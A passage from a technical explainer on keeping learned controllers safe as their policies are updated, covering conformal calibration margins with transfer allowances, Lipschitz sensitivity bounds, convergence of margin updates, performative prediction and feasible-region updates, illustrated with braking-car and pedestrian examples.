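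They tested the method on four simulated tasks. It led to far fewer violations than most of the other learning methods, but didn't eliminate them without further knowledge of the system. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters off by 20%, cut the violations by about a factor of ten, and to zero on a pendulum task. They also had the planner use a terminal set from several rounds earlier instead of the newest one. In the pendulum tests, a longer delay led to fewer violations but lower rewards.

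## How can a margin be carried over to a policy that has not yet run?

A threshold measured under one policy can still be used for the next one if engineers can bound how much the update changes the scores. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and the update cannot raise any run's score by more than 0.3. Then a margin of 0.9 is large enough for the new policy, even though nobody has run it yet. The added 0.3 is the *transfer allowance*, M.

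Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proposed this method in November 2025 for cars and drones that move among other agents. In June 2026, the same group applied it to model errors in barrier and Lyapunov controllers. Both versions work in episodes. Episode j starts with a margin r_j and the policy π_j that results from it, and then goes through five steps:

1. Run π_j from randomly drawn starting states and record the score of each run.
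2. Take a high quantile of these scores as the threshold q_j.
3. Bound how much the coming update can raise the score of any run. This bound is M_{j+1}.
4. Choose a margin r_{j+1} that is at least q_j + M_{j+1}.
5. Build π_{j+1} from r_{j+1} and use it in the next episode.

The engineers stop once the margin and the policy barely change. Without step 3, this is the simple procedure from the braking example, in which every margin could be too small.

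### Why the allowance preserves coverage

Step 4 relies on *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, a statistical method that Gendler and colleagues introduced in 2022. It gives a threshold that stays valid when the data change after calibration, as long as the change stays within a known limit. Here, the policy update changes the data.

The proof that r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + M_{j+1} is enough compares the two policies from the same starting state:

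1. The calibration runs all come from π_j, so ordinary conformal prediction applies to that policy. A share of at least 1 − α of all starting states lead to a score of at most q_j under π_j.
2. Take any one of those starting states and imagine running π_{j+1} from it instead. The score rises by at most M_{j+1}, so it is at most q_j + M_{j+1}, and therefore at most r_{j+1}.
3. So a share of at least 1 − α of all starting states lead to a score within r_{j+1} under π_{j+1}.
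4. The next episode draws its starting states from the same distribution, so this share is the coverage of the new policy.

Step 2 does not require carrying out the paired runs, because the bound covers them in advance. In the 2025 paper, the pedestrian moves partly at random, and both imagined runs use the same random disturbances.

This proof needs the bound M_{j+1} to hold for almost every starting state, so a bound on the average change is not enough. It doesn't need the new policy's runs to be exchangeable with the old ones, because q_j, M_{j+1} and π_{j+1} are fixed once calibration ends and the next starting state is independent of the calibration data.

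Coverage then leads to safety through the barrier condition, as it does for a fixed policy.

### What a limited number of runs costs

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee for the calibration set they actually have, not just on average over possible sets, because their analysis of convergence needs one. They therefore accept a small probability δ that the calibration set is misleading, and replace α with a smaller number:

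ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The threshold is the kth smallest of the n scores, where k = ⌈(1 − ᾱ)n⌉. For a target coverage of 90% (α = 0.1) and a confidence of 95% (δ = 0.05), this gives:

| Runs per episode | ᾱ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 939th smallest score |
| 200 | 0.013 | 198th smallest score |
| 150 | 0.00007 | Largest score |
| 149 or fewer | Below 0 | None |

For 90% coverage, the ordinary method would take the 901st-smallest score out of 1,000, or the 181st-smallest out of 200. With 200 runs, the correction is so large that engineers have to use the third-largest score instead. The 2026 paper's maze simulation uses 200 runs and a 90% coverage target.

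The formula requires at least 150 runs because it rests on a general-purpose inequality, but fewer runs can give the same guarantee. The largest of 29 scores covers 90% of runs with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 29 fall below the true 90% quantile is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. For 99% coverage, the formula requires almost 15,000 runs, while the direct calculation requires 299. An exact calculation like this could replace the formula without affecting the rest of the coverage proof.

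The confidence also applies to one episode at a time. Over 20 episodes with δ = 0.05, the failure probabilities could add up to 1, so there is no guarantee that all 20 calibration sets are good. Setting δ = 0.0025 in each episode gives 95% confidence in all 20 together and lowers ᾱ to 0.045 with 1,000 runs.

### How much can an update change a score?

Setting the allowance requires knowing something about how the system responds to a different policy. Both papers use *Lipschitz constants* for this. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input.

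Let D = ‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖ be the largest difference between the two policies' actions at any state. Two runs start from the same state, one under each policy, and g_t is the distance between their states after t steps, so g_0 = 0.

The actions in the two runs can differ for two reasons. The policies themselves differ, by at most D, and they are also reacting to different states. If L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy, the second effect is at most L_π g_t. Let L_x and L_u be the constants that limit how strongly the next state depends on the present state and on the action. Then

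g_{t+1} ≤ L_x g_t + L_u(D + L_π g_t) = Λg_t + L_u D, where Λ = L_x + L_u L_π.

So each step multiplies the existing distance by at most Λ and adds at most L_u D. Starting from zero, this gives

g_t ≤ L_u D(1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λ^(t−1)).

The score is the largest model error during the run. If the error has Lipschitz constants L_εx for the state and L_εu for the action, it differs between the two runs by at most L_εx g_t + L_εu(D + L_π g_t) at any time. Inserting the bound on g_t gives the transfer allowance:

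M_{j+1} = β_T‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖, with β_T = L_εu + (L_εx + L_εu L_π)L_u(1 + Λ + … + Λ^(T−1)).

The *sensitivity bound* β_T is thus the most a score can change, over a run of T steps, per unit of change in the policy. The 2025 paper derives its own β_T in the same way. Its car plans all its actions in advance, so the bound has no L_π, but it does have two sums. One covers how far the car's path shifts, and the other covers how the pedestrian's reactions to that shift accumulate.

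The length of the run matters a great deal when Λ is above 1. Over 50 steps, the sum 1 + Λ + Λ² + … comes to about 10 if Λ = 0.9, 50 if Λ = 1, and 1,164 if Λ = 1.1. Doubling the run to 100 steps hardly changes the sum for Λ = 0.9, but raises it to about 138,000 for Λ = 1.1.

For the simulated pedestrian in the 2025 paper, β_T is about 190 if one considers only distances of at least 0.8 from the car. Changing the car's velocity by 0.01 would then add 1.9 to the safety radius, although the pedestrian walks only 2.5 in the whole run. For the pendulum in the 2026 paper, gravity alone makes L_x at least 14.7, and a run lasts five seconds. The factor that replaces the sum in continuous time, (e^(ΛT) − 1)/Λ, therefore exceeds 10³⁰.

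The real pendulum is far less sensitive than that. Its controller stabilises it, so two runs that start to separate usually come back together. But the formula depends only on how strongly the policy reacts to a change of state, not in which direction, so it adds L_u L_π to Λ as though feedback always pushed the runs further apart.

### Estimating the sensitivity from data

Both papers say that β_T can be too conservative for long runs and suggest estimating it instead. In the 2025 version, engineers build policies for several margins, compare the resulting trajectories, and use the largest change in trajectory per unit of change in the policy as the estimate.

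The largest slope in a sample may well be smaller than the true maximum, so it is not automatically a safe bound. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues cite statistical results that make such an estimate a valid upper bound with confidence 1 − δ_β, under assumptions about how well the samples cover the range. The total confidence then drops from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ_β, because either the calibration or the estimate could fail. If each has a 5% chance of failing, the overall confidence is at least 90%.

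Measuring how trajectories change with the policy also requires running several policies, including some with small margins. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. On a real road, engineers would have to run unchecked policies to calculate the allowance that is supposed to make such runs safe. They could test only policies with large margins, but then they would need a reason to believe the system isn't more sensitive at smaller ones.

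### The circle inside a single update

The five steps of an episode cannot simply run one after the other. The allowance M_{j+1} depends on the difference between π_j and π_{j+1}. But π_{j+1} depends on the margin r_{j+1}, which has to include M_{j+1}. The condition to satisfy is

r ≥ q_j + β_T‖π_r − π_j‖,

with r on both sides.

This circle is much easier to deal with than the original one, because the engineers can evaluate the condition without running π_r. They already have q_j and π_j, so they can compute the policy that any candidate margin would produce.

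One solution is to search for the smallest r that satisfies the condition, which the papers call the *implicit* update. The 2025 paper's method raises r from q_j until the condition holds, then narrows in on the crossing point by repeated halving. The halving is only guaranteed to find the smallest solution if the acceptable margins form a single interval. Otherwise it may find a larger one, which is still safe but reduces performance somewhat.

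A solution always exists if q_j ≤ r_j, because keeping the old margin leaves the policy unchanged and requires no allowance. Otherwise, a solution may not exist. In the wrong-sign example, the right-hand side is at least 1.34 + 2(r + 0.3), which is greater than r for every possible r. The search would therefore have found no acceptable margin, and the engineer would not have deployed the failing filter.

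Each candidate margin requires solving the control problem again. For a feedback policy, it also requires finding the state where the old and new actions differ most. In their drone simulation, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues considered the search too computationally demanding and used only the second solution, a closed formula.

### The closed formula

The *explicit* update replaces the actual policy difference with an upper bound. Let L_U limit how much the policy changes per unit of change in the margin, so that ‖π_r − π_j‖ ≤ L_U|r − r_j|. Multiplying L_U by β_T gives the gain κ, which limits how much a score can change per unit of change in the margin. The condition becomes

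r ≥ q_j + κ|r − r_j|.

Removing the absolute value gives two cases.

If the new margin is no larger than the old one, then |r − r_j| = r_j − r. The condition becomes r ≥ q_j + κ(r_j − r), or (1 + κ)r ≥ q_j + κr_j. The smallest solution is

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ).

This is a weighted average of q_j and r_j, so it lies at or below r_j exactly when q_j ≤ r_j.

If the new margin is larger than the old one, then |r − r_j| = r − r_j, and the condition becomes (1 − κ)r ≥ q_j − κr_j. For κ < 1, the smallest solution is

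r_{j+1} = (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ),

which is above r_j exactly when q_j > r_j.

Both papers state the formula for κ < 1, but this condition is needed only when the margin has to grow. When the margin shrinks, the formula divides by 1 + κ, which is positive for any gain, so a large κ only makes the steps smaller. When the margin has to grow, each extra unit of margin requires up to κ extra units of allowance. If κ is 1 or more, the allowance grows at least as fast as the margin, so the margin never catches up.

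For the same gap between r_j and q_j, the margin also moves farther when it expands than when it shrinks. It shrinks by 1/(1 + κ) times the gap and expands by 1/(1 − κ) times the gap. With κ = 0.9, that is about half the gap when shrinking and ten times the gap when expanding.

Suppose a pedestrian swerves more when the car passes closer, so that the required radius is Q(π_r) = 1.4 − 0.4r metres. The car starts with a radius of 2 metres, and calibration gives a required radius of 0.6 metres. Using 0.6 metres directly would be unsafe, because the resulting policy requires 1.16 metres. With κ = 0.4, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.8)/1.4 = 1 metre, and the policy with that radius requires exactly 1 metre.

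The errors use up the full allowance here because they grow as fast as κ permits when the radius shrinks. In the earlier braking example, with Q(π_r) = 0.6 + 0.5r, a smaller margin leads to smaller errors. With κ = 0.5, the formula lowers a margin of 3 to 2.4, although 1.8 would be enough for the resulting policy. The formula has to allow for an increase in errors because κ limits the size of the change but not its direction. When the margin starts at 0, the formula raises it to the self-consistent value, 1.2, in one step.

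All this depends on κ being a true upper bound. The 2026 paper uses κ = 0.8 for the pendulum and κ = 0.3 for the maze. It lists these values as experiment settings and doesn't calculate them from Lipschitz constants. For the pendulum, the formula for β_T could not have produced a value near 0.8. The simulations therefore don't show that engineers can obtain a guaranteed gain of useful size.

### What else has to hold

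The 2025 paper's method requires a safe starting margin, and the paper suggests a value large enough to work for any permitted policy. This is a worst-case margin, but the car only has to drive with it until the first update. The 2026 paper's method doesn't require a safe starting margin, because the coverage proof for π_1 uses the scores from π_0 whether or not those runs were safe. The runs do have to last the full length, so that each has a score, but nothing protects the first episode. In the maze, the first margin came from calibration runs of a policy with no margin, which collided in about 74% of its evaluation runs.

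The new control problem must also have a solution. In the pedestrian example, the plan must keep a distance of 0.8 + r from the pedestrian's predicted position at every step, which may be impossible in a narrow street. If so, there is no new policy to deploy, even if the coverage calculation is correct. The engineers can keep the old policy if q_j ≤ r_j. Otherwise, they need a different controller or a better model.

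The formula may also give a margin above the largest permitted value, r_max. The 2025 paper allows engineers to reduce the margin to r_max, but the guarantee is lost if r_max is smaller than q_j + M_{j+1}. The 2026 paper assumes that this doesn't happen.

The explicit formula also requires that a small change in the margin never causes a jump in the policy. Both papers derive this from *regularity* conditions on the optimiser that picks the actions. Roughly, there must be a single best solution, and the constraints that limit it must not be redundant or only just touch it. This can fail for the car at the wall. With h = d − v²/10, raising r by 1 makes the car brake 1.03 m/s² harder at 20 m/s, but 5.1 m/s² harder at 1 m/s if the brakes allow it. The extra braking grows without limit as the speed approaches zero, because braking then has almost no immediate effect on h. So L_U exists only if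 very low speeds are excluded.

Route planning can also fail when the best plan suddenly switches from passing in front of a pedestrian to passing behind as the safety radius grows. The 2025 paper's conditions rule out such jumps by assuming a convex problem, in which any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. But its pedestrian simulation isn't convex, since the average of a path in front of the pedestrian and a path behind can go straight through the pedestrian. The conditions therefore don't exclude a jump in the simulation, though one may not have occurred. The implicit search handles jumps better because it uses the actual difference between the two policies.

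The constants also have to hold wherever the system might go. The 2026 paper assumes a bounded region that contains every run under every margin in the permitted range. Measurements alone can't justify this assumption. Engineers also need to know something about policies they have never run and about how fast the unknown dynamics can change. This is less than a full worst-case bound on the model error, since the size of the error still comes from measurements.

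### Limiting the policy change instead

The methods above enlarge the margin to cover whatever policy change the new margin causes. *Conformal Policy Control* instead limits the change. It starts from a policy known to be safe and an untested optimised policy. Both must choose their actions at random, with calculable probabilities.

The method divides each action's probability under the optimised policy by its probability under the safe policy, and caps this ratio. As the cap rises from very low to very high, the resulting policy goes from nearly the safe policy to nearly the optimised one.

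Suppose the safe policy chooses action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. A never causes harm and B causes harm half the time, so the overall risk is 5%. The optimised policy chooses B 30% of the time, three times as often. Counting each B case in the old data three times gives an estimated risk of 15% for the optimised policy. If the user tolerates a risk of 10%, the ratio of the optimised policy's probability of choosing B to the safe policy's can be at most 2, so the optimised policy can choose B at most 20% of the time.

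These estimates are uncertain with real data, so someone who tries many caps and picks the highest one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk the data understate. *Conformal Policy Control* therefore tries caps from the most cautious upwards and accepts one only if it and all the more cautious ones tried pass. It also corrects for the limited amount of data. To apply the cap during operation, the system draws a proposed action, accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio, and draws again if the proposal is rejected. A user can change the risk tolerance without retraining either policy, though rejected proposals add computing time.

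This guarantees that the expected loss, which can be any bounded measure of harm, stays at or below α. The proof requires that replacing one calibration example doesn't change the outcome much. It needs no Lipschitz constants for the environment because, assuming the environment doesn't change over time, it responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it. Only the frequency of each action changes with the policy, and one can calculate that before the new policy runs.

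This suits the paper's applications, which include answering medical questions and designing biological molecules. It is harder to apply to a barrier filter, which always picks the same action in a given state. If the old filter brakes at 4.8 m/s² in some state and the new one at 5.8, the old one never brakes at 5.8 there, so the ratio is infinite and the old runs contain no information about the new action. Adding randomness to the policy would make the ratio finite, but the ratios multiply over a run. Even if each of 50 actions is at most 1.1 times as likely as before, a whole run can be up to 117 times as likely.

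## Do the margin updates converge?

The transfer allowance keeps each new policy's coverage on target, but it doesn't show whether the margins converge or to what value. Engineers want the margin to settle so that they can stop recalibrating and keep one policy. T(r) denotes Q(π_r), the true (1 − α) quantile of the scores under the policy that margin r produces. (The T in β_T, the length of a run, is unrelated.) A self-consistent margin r* is a fixed point, T(r*) = r*. Whether the updates converge to r* depends on the shape of T and on the update rule.

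### Is there a self-consistent margin?

Economists asked a similar question long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that an influential economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

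Their argument also works for margins. Suppose T is continuous, and every margin between 0 and some r_max leads to a quantile in the same range. Then T(0) ≥ 0 and T(r_max) ≤ r_max, so by continuity T(r) = r for some margin r in that range. In the wrong-sign example, the required margin always exceeds the chosen one, so no suitable r_max exists.

Continuity doesn't limit the number of fixed points. Suppose a car's model is good for gentle braking and poor for hard braking. T(r) is 0.5 for margins up to 1, rises linearly to 2 at r = 1.75, and stays at 2 after that. This function has three fixed points: 0.5, 1.5 and 2. An engineer who starts with a margin of 3 measures 2, builds the policy for 2, measures 2 again and stops. But a margin of 0.5 would also have been large enough for the policy built for it, which brakes much more gently, and the car needs the larger margin only because it brakes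 so hard.

A fixed point is *stable* under an update rule if margins that start near it move towards it. The simplest rule is *plain recalibration*, r_{j+1} = T(r_j), which uses the measured quantile as the next margin with no added allowance. Under this rule, 0.5 and 2 are stable and 1.5 is not. A margin of 1.6 is updated to 1.7, 1.9 and then 2, while a margin of 1.4 is updated to 1.3, 1.1, 0.7 and then 0.5. Near a fixed point, each update multiplies the margin's distance from that point by roughly the absolute value of T's slope there, so the distance shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1.

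The gain κ limits this slope, because the quantile can't change by more than the largest change in any run's score. For κ < 1, T is a *contraction*, a function that brings any two inputs closer together. T can't have two fixed points, because it would leave the distance between them unchanged.

A contraction defined for all margins from 0 upwards also has at least one fixed point. T(r) is at most T(0) + κr, which is no larger than r once r reaches T(0)/(1 − κ), so T(r) = r at some margin no larger than that. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume in both papers that r* exists. The other assumptions in the 2025 paper already imply this, but in the 2026 paper the contraction holds only on a permitted range of margins, and r* could lie outside it. For instance, if the braking example with T(r) = 0.6 + 0.5r allowed only margins up to 1, the self-consistent value of 1.2 would be excluded.

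### Recalibration without an allowance

Plain recalibration can fail to converge even when there is exactly one self-consistent margin. One example is T(r) = 3 − 1.5r, where a larger margin leads to smaller errors, as with a pedestrian who swerves less when the car keeps its distance. The fixed point is 1.2. Starting from a margin of 1, the updates give 1.5, 0.75, 1.875 and about 0.19. Each update moves the margin to the other side of 1.2 and 1.5 times as far from it.

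This can't go on forever, because a score is never negative. If T(r) stays at 0 for all margins above 2, the next margins are 2.72, 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on. The engineer then deploys a policy with no margin in every second episode, when it needs a margin of 3.

With a gentler slope, the margins converge, but the policies along the way can still be unsafe. For example, if T(r) = 1.8 − 0.5r, a starting margin of 2 is more than enough because T(2) = 0.8. Plain recalibration uses 0.8 as the next margin, but the resulting policy requires 1.4. The next margins are 1.4, 1.1, 1.25 and 1.175, which approach 1.2 from alternating sides. Every margin below 1.2 is too small for the policy it produces. The explicit rule with κ = 0.5 instead gives (0.8 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5 = 1.2, so it reaches the self-consistent margin in one step without deploying a margin that is too small.

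The allowance isn't always worth including, though. In the braking example, where T(r) = 0.6 + 0.5r, plain recalibration from above the self-consistent margin of 1.2 already keeps every margin large enough, and it halves the distance to 1.2 with each update. The explicit rule with κ = 0.5 reduces that distance by only a third per update, so it needs 11 updates to get from 2 to within 0.01 of 1.2, while plain recalibration needs seven.

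The two examples differ in the direction T moves as the margin shrinks. If a smaller margin never leads to larger errors, and the starting margin is large enough, plain recalibration stays valid throughout. The new margin T(r_j) is no larger than r_j, so the new policy's quantile is no larger than T(r_j). But engineers would have to know this direction before deploying the smaller margin, and they can't learn it from measurements under the old policy.

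*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang et al., 2025) presents a method that alternates between planning a robot's motion, using the current uncertainty about where people will walk, and applying conformal prediction to people's motion given that plan. In simulations, the method struck a good balance between efficient navigation, social awareness and uncertainty estimates. But the example with a slope of −1.5 shows how such an alternation can cycle forever. The method would then never converge, and according to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, its safety guarantee depends on convergence. Huang and colleagues leave to future work both tests with real crowds and cases where the planner finds no acceptable plan.

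### What the convergence theorem proves

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove essentially the same convergence theorem in both papers, for the explicit update. Let e_j = |r_j − r*| be the distance from the self-consistent margin, and let η_j = q_j − T(r_j) be the sampling error, the difference between the measured threshold and the true quantile. Subtracting r* in the update formula gives

(1 + κ)(r_{j+1} − r*) = [T(r_j) − r*] + κ(r_j − r*) + η_j

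if the margin shrinks, and

(1 − κ)(r_{j+1} − r*) = [T(r_j) − r*] − κ(r_j − r*) + η_j

if it grows. The bracket is at most κe_j in size because r* = T(r*), and so is the term after it. The right-hand side is therefore at most 2κe_j + |η_j| in either case. Dividing by the smaller factor, 1 − κ, gives a bound that holds for every update:

e_{j+1} ≤ (2κe_j + |η_j|)/(1 − κ).

Apart from the sampling error, each update thus multiplies the distance by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). This *error factor* is below 1 exactly when κ < 1/3. If κ < 1/3 and the sampling error never exceeds C, the bound on the distance approaches C/(1 − 3κ) as the updates continue. This limit is about 1.4 times C for κ = 0.1 and ten times C for κ = 0.3, the value in the maze simulation. It grows without limit as κ approaches 1/3.

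The size of C depends on the number of runs and on how densely the scores cluster around the quantile. If few runs have scores near the quantile, a small error in the share of runs below the threshold becomes a large error in the threshold. Suppose the scores are spread evenly over one metre. With 1,000 runs, a coverage target of 90% and δ = 0.05, the bound on the sampling error is about 0.08 metres. About half of this comes from random variation in the sample, and the rest from deliberately choosing a stricter quantile. The limiting distance from r* is then at most 0.12 metres for κ = 0.1, but 0.82 metres for κ = 0.3.

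The probabilistic bound in the 2026 paper also needs enough runs that the relevant quantile levels stay below 100%. For 90% coverage and δ = 0.05, that means at least 667 runs per episode. The maze simulation uses 200, so this bound doesn't apply to it, even though its κ is below 1/3.

With a fixed number of runs per episode, the theorem only places the margin within a band around r*. For exact convergence, the number of runs must grow without limit, and the stricter quantile must approach the target quantile.

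### What changes without sampling error

The condition κ < 1/3 comes from using the worst case for both directions at once. The following calculation is not in either paper but uses the same two formulas. If engineers know T(r_j) exactly, so that η_j = 0, and κ is a true upper bound below 1, the explicit update always converges.

Suppose first that the margin is above r*. Because T changes by at most κ per unit of margin, T(r_j) is below r_j, so the margin shrinks. In the formula for shrinking, the bracket lies between −κe_j and κe_j, and the next term is κe_j, so their sum is between 0 and 2κe_j. The new margin is therefore still at or above r*, and its distance from r* is at most 2κ/(1 + κ) times the old one, a factor below 1 for every κ < 1.

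If the margin is below r*, then T(r_j) is above r_j, so the margin grows. The term after the bracket is again κe_j, because r_j − r* is now negative and is subtracted. The sum is between 0 and 2κe_j, as before, but is now divided by 1 − κ. The margin therefore jumps to r* or beyond, and from there it can only come down, so it jumps upward at most once.

For example, with T(r) = 1.8 − 0.5r and κ = 0.5, a margin of 0 jumps to 3.6, twice as far from 1.2 as before. The next update brings it down to exactly 1.2. The published error factor exceeds 1 because a single jump can increase the distance when κ is above 1/3, but without sampling error the jump can't happen again.

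| κ | Error factor in the theorem | Limiting bound in the theorem | Without sampling error: largest jump from below | Without sampling error: largest factor from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.4C | 0.22 times the distance | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 10C | 0.86 times the distance | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 2 | None | 2 times the distance | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 3 | None | 3 times the distance | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 8 | None | 8 times the distance | 0.89 |
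| 0.9 | 18 | None | 18 times the distance | 0.95 |

Convergence can still be slow. With κ = 0.9, the first jump could leave the margin 18 times as far from r* as it started, and getting back to the original distance could then take 54 updates. The jump could also push the margin past the largest value that the brakes can handle. These are worst cases, but they are a good reason to start from a margin that is too large.

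Starting from a large enough margin has another advantage: without sampling error, the explicit rule then converges for *any* finite κ. The allowance guarantees that each new margin is large enough for its own policy, so the margin never has to grow. Because it only falls and can't go below zero, it must approach a limit, where T(r) = r. For T(r) = 3 − 1.5r, with a floor at 0, plain recalibration ended up alternating between 0 and 3, but the explicit rule with κ = 1.5 goes from 3 to 1.8 and then to 1.2. For κ ≥ 1, however, there may be several self-consistent margins, and the rule stops at the first one it reaches on the way down. In the example with three fixed points, it would stop at 2.

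Sampling error can break this pattern. If a threshold is estimated too low, the margin can fall below r*, and the next update can jump up again. The calculation therefore doesn't extend to measured thresholds, for which the published theorem guarantees a limiting error only if κ < 1/3. The theorem doesn't rule out that the margins settle when κ is larger.

### Confidence over many episodes

A misleading calibration set affects coverage for only one update. The engineers measure the threshold afresh under whichever policy is running, so the guarantee for the next policy depends only on the latest calibration set.

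Convergence requires a stronger condition, because the bound on the distance from r* holds only if the sampling error is small in every episode. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add up the failure probabilities to get a joint confidence of at least 1 − Σδ_j. For the maze simulation's 20 episodes with δ = 0.05, this lower bound is zero, although each policy's own guarantee still holds and the expected number of misleading sets is at most one.

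Adding the probabilities is a little pessimistic. Every episode uses new runs, so each set has at least a 95% chance of being good, regardless of earlier episodes. Multiplying these chances gives a joint confidence of at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which is better than zero but still a level few engineers would rely on.

The 2026 paper's long-run result requires the sum of all the δ_j to stay below 1, so a constant δ can't work for an endless sequence of episodes. One option is to halve δ each episode, starting at 0.025, so that the sum is 0.05. This requires a modest increase in runs. For 90% coverage, the minimum number of runs needed to get any threshold is 185 in the first episode and rises by about 35 per episode, reaching 843 in the 20th.

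### When a prediction changes its own data

Machine-learning researchers study the same circularity under the name *performative prediction*, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. A deployed model influences the data that engineers later use to train and test it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts light traffic on a route, which leads drivers to switch to that route and fill it. Predictions can also help make themselves true. A video platform that predicts a viewer will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the viewer more likely to watch it.

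After a model with parameters θ is deployed, the data have distribution D(θ). The model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on D(θ). Retraining on that data then gives engineers no reason to change the model, just as recalibrating at r* gives r* back.

*Repeated retraining* fits each new model to the data that the previous model produced. It corresponds to plain recalibration, and its convergence condition has the same form. The condition involves three quantities:

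- ε, the sensitivity of the data: how far the distribution moves per unit of change in the parameters. Researchers measure this with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift the data to turn one distribution into the other.
- b, the smoothness of the loss: how strongly a change in a data point affects the loss's gradient, the slope that training follows.
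- m, the curvature of the loss: how sharply it rises on either side of its minimum.

If εb/m < 1, retraining is a contraction, so there is exactly one stable model and each round multiplies the distance from it by at most εb/m. A ratio of 0.5 at least halves the distance each time. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of the three assumptions is dropped. In particular, the loss must curve upwards strongly enough for the gain from retraining to outweigh the shift in the data. Convexity, which only requires that the loss never curve downwards, isn't enough.

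A stable model need not be the best one. Suppose a forecaster publishes an expected price θ, and the actual price then has a mean of 1 + 0.5θ and a standard deviation of θ, so higher forecasts make the price both higher and more volatile. Repeated retraining with squared error converges to θ = 2, where the forecast equals the mean price and the mean squared error is the variance, 4. A forecast of 0.4 would lead to a mean price of 1.2, so it would be off by 0.8 on average, but its mean squared error would be only 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. That forecast isn't stable, because retraining would raise it toward 1.2.

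The low forecast does better because it steers the price towards values that are easier to predict. Data collected at the stable point don't show this, because they contain no information about what would happen after a different forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) concludes that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions affect the data, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

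For safety margins, the case that the self-consistent value is optimal is stronger. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2025) show that the planner's cost never falls when the margin grows, because a larger margin only removes plans from the permitted set. If κ < 1, every margin below r* is too small for the policy it produces. So r* is the smallest margin that meets the coverage target, and no larger margin has a lower cost. This only compares margins for the same planner and predictor. A car that drives so that pedestrians are easier to predict might do better than any of them.

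### Lowering a threshold in a fixed number of rounds

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines performative prediction with a guarantee for every deployed threshold. Its main example is a bank that lends to applicants whose predicted risk of default is low enough. A higher threshold λ makes the bank more cautious, so it makes fewer loans. Lending policies can change how people spend, which changes the data the bank uses to predict defaults.

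The bank starts with a λ so high that it has no losses, and then lowers it in rounds. For each candidate λ, it adds up three numbers:

1. the average loss that λ would have caused among the previous round's applicants;
2. an allowance for the limited number of applicants;
3. τ(λ_old − λ), an allowance for the way applicants will respond to the change.

The bank picks the lowest λ for which the total stays within the tolerated loss α. The third number plays the same role as the transfer allowance in the explicit update. It is large enough if τ exceeds the true sensitivity, which is the most the distribution of losses can shift per unit change in the threshold. That sensitivity is usually unknown, so Li and colleagues suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the problem. Engineers face the same difficulty with κ.

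The procedure stops when a round lowers λ by less than a preset minimum. Because λ can only fall and has a limited range, this minimum also gives a cap on the number of rounds that is known in advance. Li and colleagues divide δ by that cap, so the failure probabilities across all rounds add up to at most δ.

Suppose λ can range from 0 to 1, τ is 0.5, the sampling allowance is 0.01, and the bank wants its final average loss within 0.05 of the tolerated loss. The minimum step is (0.05 − 2 × 0.01)/(2 × 0.5) = 0.03, so there can be at most 34 rounds. For an overall δ of 0.05, each round may fail with probability 0.0015. If losses lie between 0 and 1, each round needs about 36,000 applicants, by a standard inequality.

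There is no equivalent of the condition κ < 1/3, because the threshold never has to rise. A larger τ only means smaller steps and more rounds. But this depends on a safe starting point, which a bank can get by lending to nobody. A controller would have to start with a margin known to be large enough. The 2026 method for barrier and Lyapunov controllers doesn't start with such a margin, so its margins may have to grow.

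## Can the safe region and the policy improve together?

A margin is a single number for the whole system, so changing it affects the policy everywhere. A feasible region instead shows whether the policy is safe from each state. Researchers have used this information to design updates that improve a policy without making any previously safe state unsafe.

In a simplified version of the car-and-wall example, distances and speeds are whole numbers. At each step, the car cuts its speed by b and then moves forward by its new speed. From speed 4, gentle braking (b = 1) takes the car through speeds 3, 2, 1 and 0, so it needs 6 units of distance to stop. Hard braking (b = 2) takes it through 2 and 0, so it needs only 2.

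| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance needed with gentle braking | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Distance needed with hard braking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A car at distance 4 and speed 4 is therefore inside the feasible region of hard braking but outside that of gentle braking.

### Staying inside the old region

Suppose an engineer knows the feasible region X of the old policy and wants to deploy a new one. The new policy is safe from every state in X if, at each of those states, its action leads to a state that is also in X. The proof is a short induction:

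1. A run that starts in X is still in X after one step. The same reasoning applies to the next step and to every later one, so the run never leaves X.
2. Every state in X satisfies the safety constraint, because otherwise the old policy would already be breaking the constraint there.
3. So the new policy never breaks the constraint from any state in X. Its own feasible region contains all of X and may be larger.

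The engineer can check this condition before the new policy runs, using only the old region and a model of the dynamics. Bastani's shield relies on the same argument, but always uses the recoverable states of a fixed backup policy. Here, the engineer can replace X with the new policy's region after each update, so the next update is less constrained.

The condition can reject safe policies. Suppose the old policy is gentle braking and the car is at distance 6 and speed 4. Coasting for one step would take it to distance 2 at speed 4, which is outside the old region. The update must therefore reject coasting, even though a policy that coasted for one step and then braked hard would stop in time.

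Between 2018 and 2023, researchers turned this idea into several iterative schemes. In their exact forms, these schemes assume a finite number of states and actions and a complete evaluation of the policy before each update.

### A cost budget built from the current policy

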